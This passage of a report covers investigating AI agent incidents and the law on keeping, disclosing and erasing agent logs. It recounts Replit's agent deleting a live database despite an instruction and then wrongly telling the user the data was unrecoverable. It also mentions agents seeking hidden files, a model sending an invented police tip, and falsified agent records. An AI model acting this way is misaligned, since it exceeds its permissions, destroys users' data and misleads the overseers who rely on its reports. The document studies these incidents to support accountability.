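Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. In Zhao's terms, the claim that the agents sought hidden files is supported, but the claim that they obtained no sensitive data is undecidable. The website owners could reduce this uncertainty with their server logs, and OpenAI could with its transcripts.

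#### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. No similar test could check whether the agent had panicked, so that claim belongs in the record as the agent's statement, not as the cause of the incident.

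#### What each investigator lacked

| Case | Main evidence | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Anthropic's account of the run; the police's record of the tip | The model sent an invented tip | Whether similar actions remain undiscovered |
| Public-data inquiry | Web archives, scan reports and a saved message | Agents requested hidden files and reached test sites | Whether they obtained sensitive data |
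| Replit | The user's account and Replit's confirmation; a successful restore | The agent deleted a live database, and the data was recoverable | Why the agent deleted it |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper by Ezell and co-authors, explains why inquiries like the one by Asymmetric Security run out of evidence. Reports of AI incidents rely mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The paper recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this material and give it to investigators on request, along with documentation of the system and its tools.

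Each kind of material would help answer a different question. The agents' browsing histories could show which pages they retrieved from the Australian sites. A list of the Replit agent's tools and permissions could show why it was able to delete a live database. If the July researchers had been able to run OpenAI's main model again, they could have tested whether it behaved the same way when its task was possible.

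For the halt on 18 November, the company should therefore save, in addition to the log, the version of the model, the agent's instructions, the harness's code and settings, and the list of tools with their permissions. It should save these for ordinary runs too, since an investigator may need them for a run that nobody halted.

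## Keeping, disclosing and deleting records under the law

The company in the deletion case probably has no specific legal duty to log what its coding agent does, because laws on AI records mostly cover high-risk uses or the largest models, and deleting old test files involves neither. General rules on evidence and privacy still apply, and they can conflict. A court may need the record of 18 November years later, while the customer whose surname is in a file path may want it erased.

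### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. An agent therefore has to meet the Act's logging rules only if it is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and law enforcement. AI in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. If the company used an agent to screen job applicants, Annex III would probably apply.

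The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; suspend a system that may present a risk |
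| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. A halt caused by dangerous behaviour would presumably count. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

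Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month retention minimum in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. The minimum covers only logs that the company controls. A deployer that rents a hosted agent may control very few, so its contract should state who keeps the rest.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The article doesn't specify what record the deployer must make of the suspension.

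Six months is short for an investigation. The European Union gave its AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some of these systems, five years to impose fines. A provider that keeps a log for only six months could lawfully delete it more than four years before the time for imposing fines runs out. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but the order comes too late for any log the company has already deleted.

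### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For the uses listed in Annex III, Articles 12, 19 and 26 now take effect on 2 December 2027. Products under Annex I have until 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company could therefore run an older high-risk agent for years without the logs that a new one would need.

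The start date for incident reports is less clear. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its date as 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The later dates make more sense, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also doesn't list incident reports among the rules that authorities began enforcing in August 2026. A provider with a serious incident before December 2027 would still be wise to report it.

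### What the Act leaves open

The Act does not mention hash chains, a second writer or a field for halts. A provider could argue that a plain file written by the harness satisfies Article 12, even though the harness could omit a refusal or invent one. Zhao also criticizes Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a given claim about a system.

Two standards may fill some of the gaps. One of them, the European draft prEN 18229-1, is meant to become a *harmonised standard* for logging. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for a law, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft's topics, as listed by the German engineering association VDE, include choosing which events to log through risk management, logging for monitoring after sale, events for deployers to monitor, and instructions for use. The draft separates changes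 inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users. Halts are not a separate topic, though they would fit among the events for deployers to monitor.

The European draft refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as setting out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Agent logs currently lack shared names for the parts of an entry, and an information model could give companies those names.

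*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for national comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, already lists the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", though the German version is still based on a final draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition, which would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline.

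### Reporting an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing fifty test files would probably not qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

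The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This restriction shouldn't prevent a halt, since Article 26 can require one. Retraining the model, rewriting the deletion rule or wiping the container is riskier. A provider should stop the system, copy its state and then send the first report before repairing anything.

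Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign the code agree to provide an update every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Five years suits the pace of investigations much better than six months.

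Two US states have passed similar reporting laws for frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
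| General duty to keep agents' logs | None | None |

California also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could write this report without keeping the underlying log. SB 53 does require developers to keep for five years the full text of anything they redact from their published safety documents.

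SB 53's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An agent that falsified its transcript might therefore trigger a report, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so an injured person can't obtain one with an ordinary records request.

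### A precedent from finance

US securities law is much more specific about storage. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities. From 1997, firms that kept records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, and firms may now choose either:

- *Write-once storage*, which a cloud object lock can provide.
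- *A complete audit trail*, which records every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must be able to recreate the original record.

A hash chain alone would not satisfy the second option, because it can show that someone edited the entry for the 51st request but can't restore the original wording. A system that keeps every earlier version of an entry, with the name of whoever changed it, could qualify.

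The rule also requires a senior officer or an outside party to commit to giving regulators access to the records if the firm fails to. For a halt record, the auditor who holds the encrypted deposit could make the same commitment. The rule doesn't apply to AI logs in general, but it shows that a regulator can set firm requirements for a record without mandating a single technology.

### From log to evidence

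Suppose one of the fifty deleted files belonged to a customer, who sues the company in a US federal court. The company offers its log to show that the deletion rule halted the agent. The judge has to consider whether the log is authentic and whether the rule against hearsay excludes it. If the judge admits the log, the jury decides how much to believe it.

For authenticity, the company needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the company claims. Since 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a written certificate replace a witness at this stage:

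| Rule | What a qualified person certifies | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | An electronic process that produces accurate results generated the record | An engineer explains how the recorder captures requests and refusals |
| 902(14) | A process of digital identification shows that a copy matches the original data | A forensic examiner compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the stored log |

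The company must give the customer reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the log and the certificate. The customer can then contest either.

Certification under Rule 902(14) covers only the copying, so an examiner could truthfully certify an exact copy of each of the 28 records that Dai and colleagues falsified. The bytes were the same as when the harness wrote them. A matching hash proves that the copy is exact, but it doesn't prove that the agent did what the record describes.

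A certificate under Rule 902(13) covers the process that made the record. An engineer certifying SWE-agent's log would have to address the finding that the log lost 9% of the model's tool calls. The company's own acceptance test results would be a good basis for a certificate, and the customer's lawyer would want to see any failures. Even a sound certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. In an example from the rule's official note, a printout of a web page is certified, but the defendant can still argue that someone else posted the statement on the page.

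Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person makes, so courts have generally held that output a machine generates on its own is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this to a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. The harness's entry for the refusal should likewise not be hearsay, but an engineer's typed reason for a manual stop can be, because a person wrote it.

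The company could offer the typed reason under the business-records exception. This covers a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, as a routine part of a regular activity, unless the other side shows that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy. An entry that the company's procedure requires after every halt is a good candidate, much stronger than a report written weeks later with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because its main use was in litigation.

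The customer could use the engineer's note even if the company could not. A statement by a company's employee about a matter within their job is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against the company.

An AI-written summary of the log may also have to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses. Rule 707, which the federal judiciary proposed in 2025, would apply that standard to machine output that amounts to expert opinion, even when no expert presents it. The rule probably would not cover a simple count of deletions, but it might cover the summarizing AI's conclusion about why the agent chose a file.

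### Erasing one entry without breaking the log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. The request can succeed if, for example, the company no longer needs the data. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, and locked storage would prevent the deletion anyway.

The usual solution is to plan for erasure when writing the entry:

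1. The recorder separates personal content, such as the path of the 51st file, from the facts that explain the halt, such as the rule, the count and the time.
2. It encrypts the personal content under a new random key used for nothing else.
3. It puts the bare facts and a hash of the *encrypted* content in the chain, and stores the encrypted content separately.
4. It keeps the key in another store, one that allows deletion.
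5. To erase the content, the company destroys every copy of the key and logs that it has done so.

The chain still verifies because none of its entries has changed. A reader can still see that a 51st request exceeded the limit, but not which file it named.

The third step matters because a hash of the plain path would remain after the erasure, and the path is easy to guess. Someone making a million guesses a second could try 200,000 surnames in the path in a fifth of a second. Without the key, nobody can test guesses this way against a hash of the encrypted content.

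The keys also have to be independent. If the recorder derives them all from one master key, anyone with the master key can recreate a key the company has destroyed. The same is true of a batch key like the one in the Agent Flight Recorder. Backups of the key store should be kept only briefly, and the law firm that holds keys for the auditor's deposit must destroy its copy too. The path may also appear in the proxy's log, the kernel's log and the model provider's copies, and this key doesn't protect any of those.

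### Whether regulators accept it

Privacy regulators have not generally approved destroying a key as a way to erase data, and they have mostly addressed the question in guidance on blockchains. In 2018 France's regulator, the CNIL, wrote that deleting the key or the data held elsewhere can come close to erasure, but it did not treat either step as strictly equivalent to erasure.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was stricter in draft guidelines of April 2025. It says that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and warns that encryption that is strong today may weaken over time. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase the data.

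The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that data with the identifying details removed is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. A witness therefore has a good argument that it holds no personal data if it has only the root of a Merkle tree and no realistic way to identify anyone from it. The company's argument is weaker while it still has other records that could identify the customer.

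Strangers can download encrypted content from a public blockchain but not from a company's log, so destroying the key is safer for the log. But the company chose the storage lock, so a regulator may be less sympathetic if the lock prevents deletion. The cautious approach is to destroy the key at once and delete the encrypted content when the lock expires. The lock should therefore last no longer than the company can justify.

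### When a lawsuit is likely

The right to erasure has exceptions. A company may keep personal data, but only as far as necessary, to meet a legal obligation, such as the AI Act's six-month minimum, or for legal claims. The customer may also want the data kept. If the company no longer needs the data but a person needs it for a legal claim, the GDPR lets that person ask the company to restrict its use instead of deleting it.

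In the US, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. To do this, it issues a *legal hold*, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. If the company loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the court order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

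For an encrypted log, the hold must cover the keys. Locked storage would preserve the encrypted path of the customer's file, but if an automatic job destroyed the key, the company would have kept only unreadable data. Each situation calls for different treatment:

| Situation | Key | Encrypted content | Bare facts and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Valid erasure request, no claim expected | Destroy every copy | Delete when the lock expires | Keep |
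| Legal hold | Keep, with access limited to the case | Keep, and extend the lock if needed | Keep |
| Hold ends, with an erasure request waiting | Destroy every copy | Delete when the lock expires | Keep |

A US legal hold does not automatically override the GDPR, because the company still has to show that it needs the particular data for the claim. A hold on every log the agent ever produced would be hard to defend, but one limited to the entries about the 18 November run and the people whose files it touched would be much easier. The company should log who imposed the hold, which entries it covers and when someone will review it, so that it doesn't become a permanent reason to refuse erasure.
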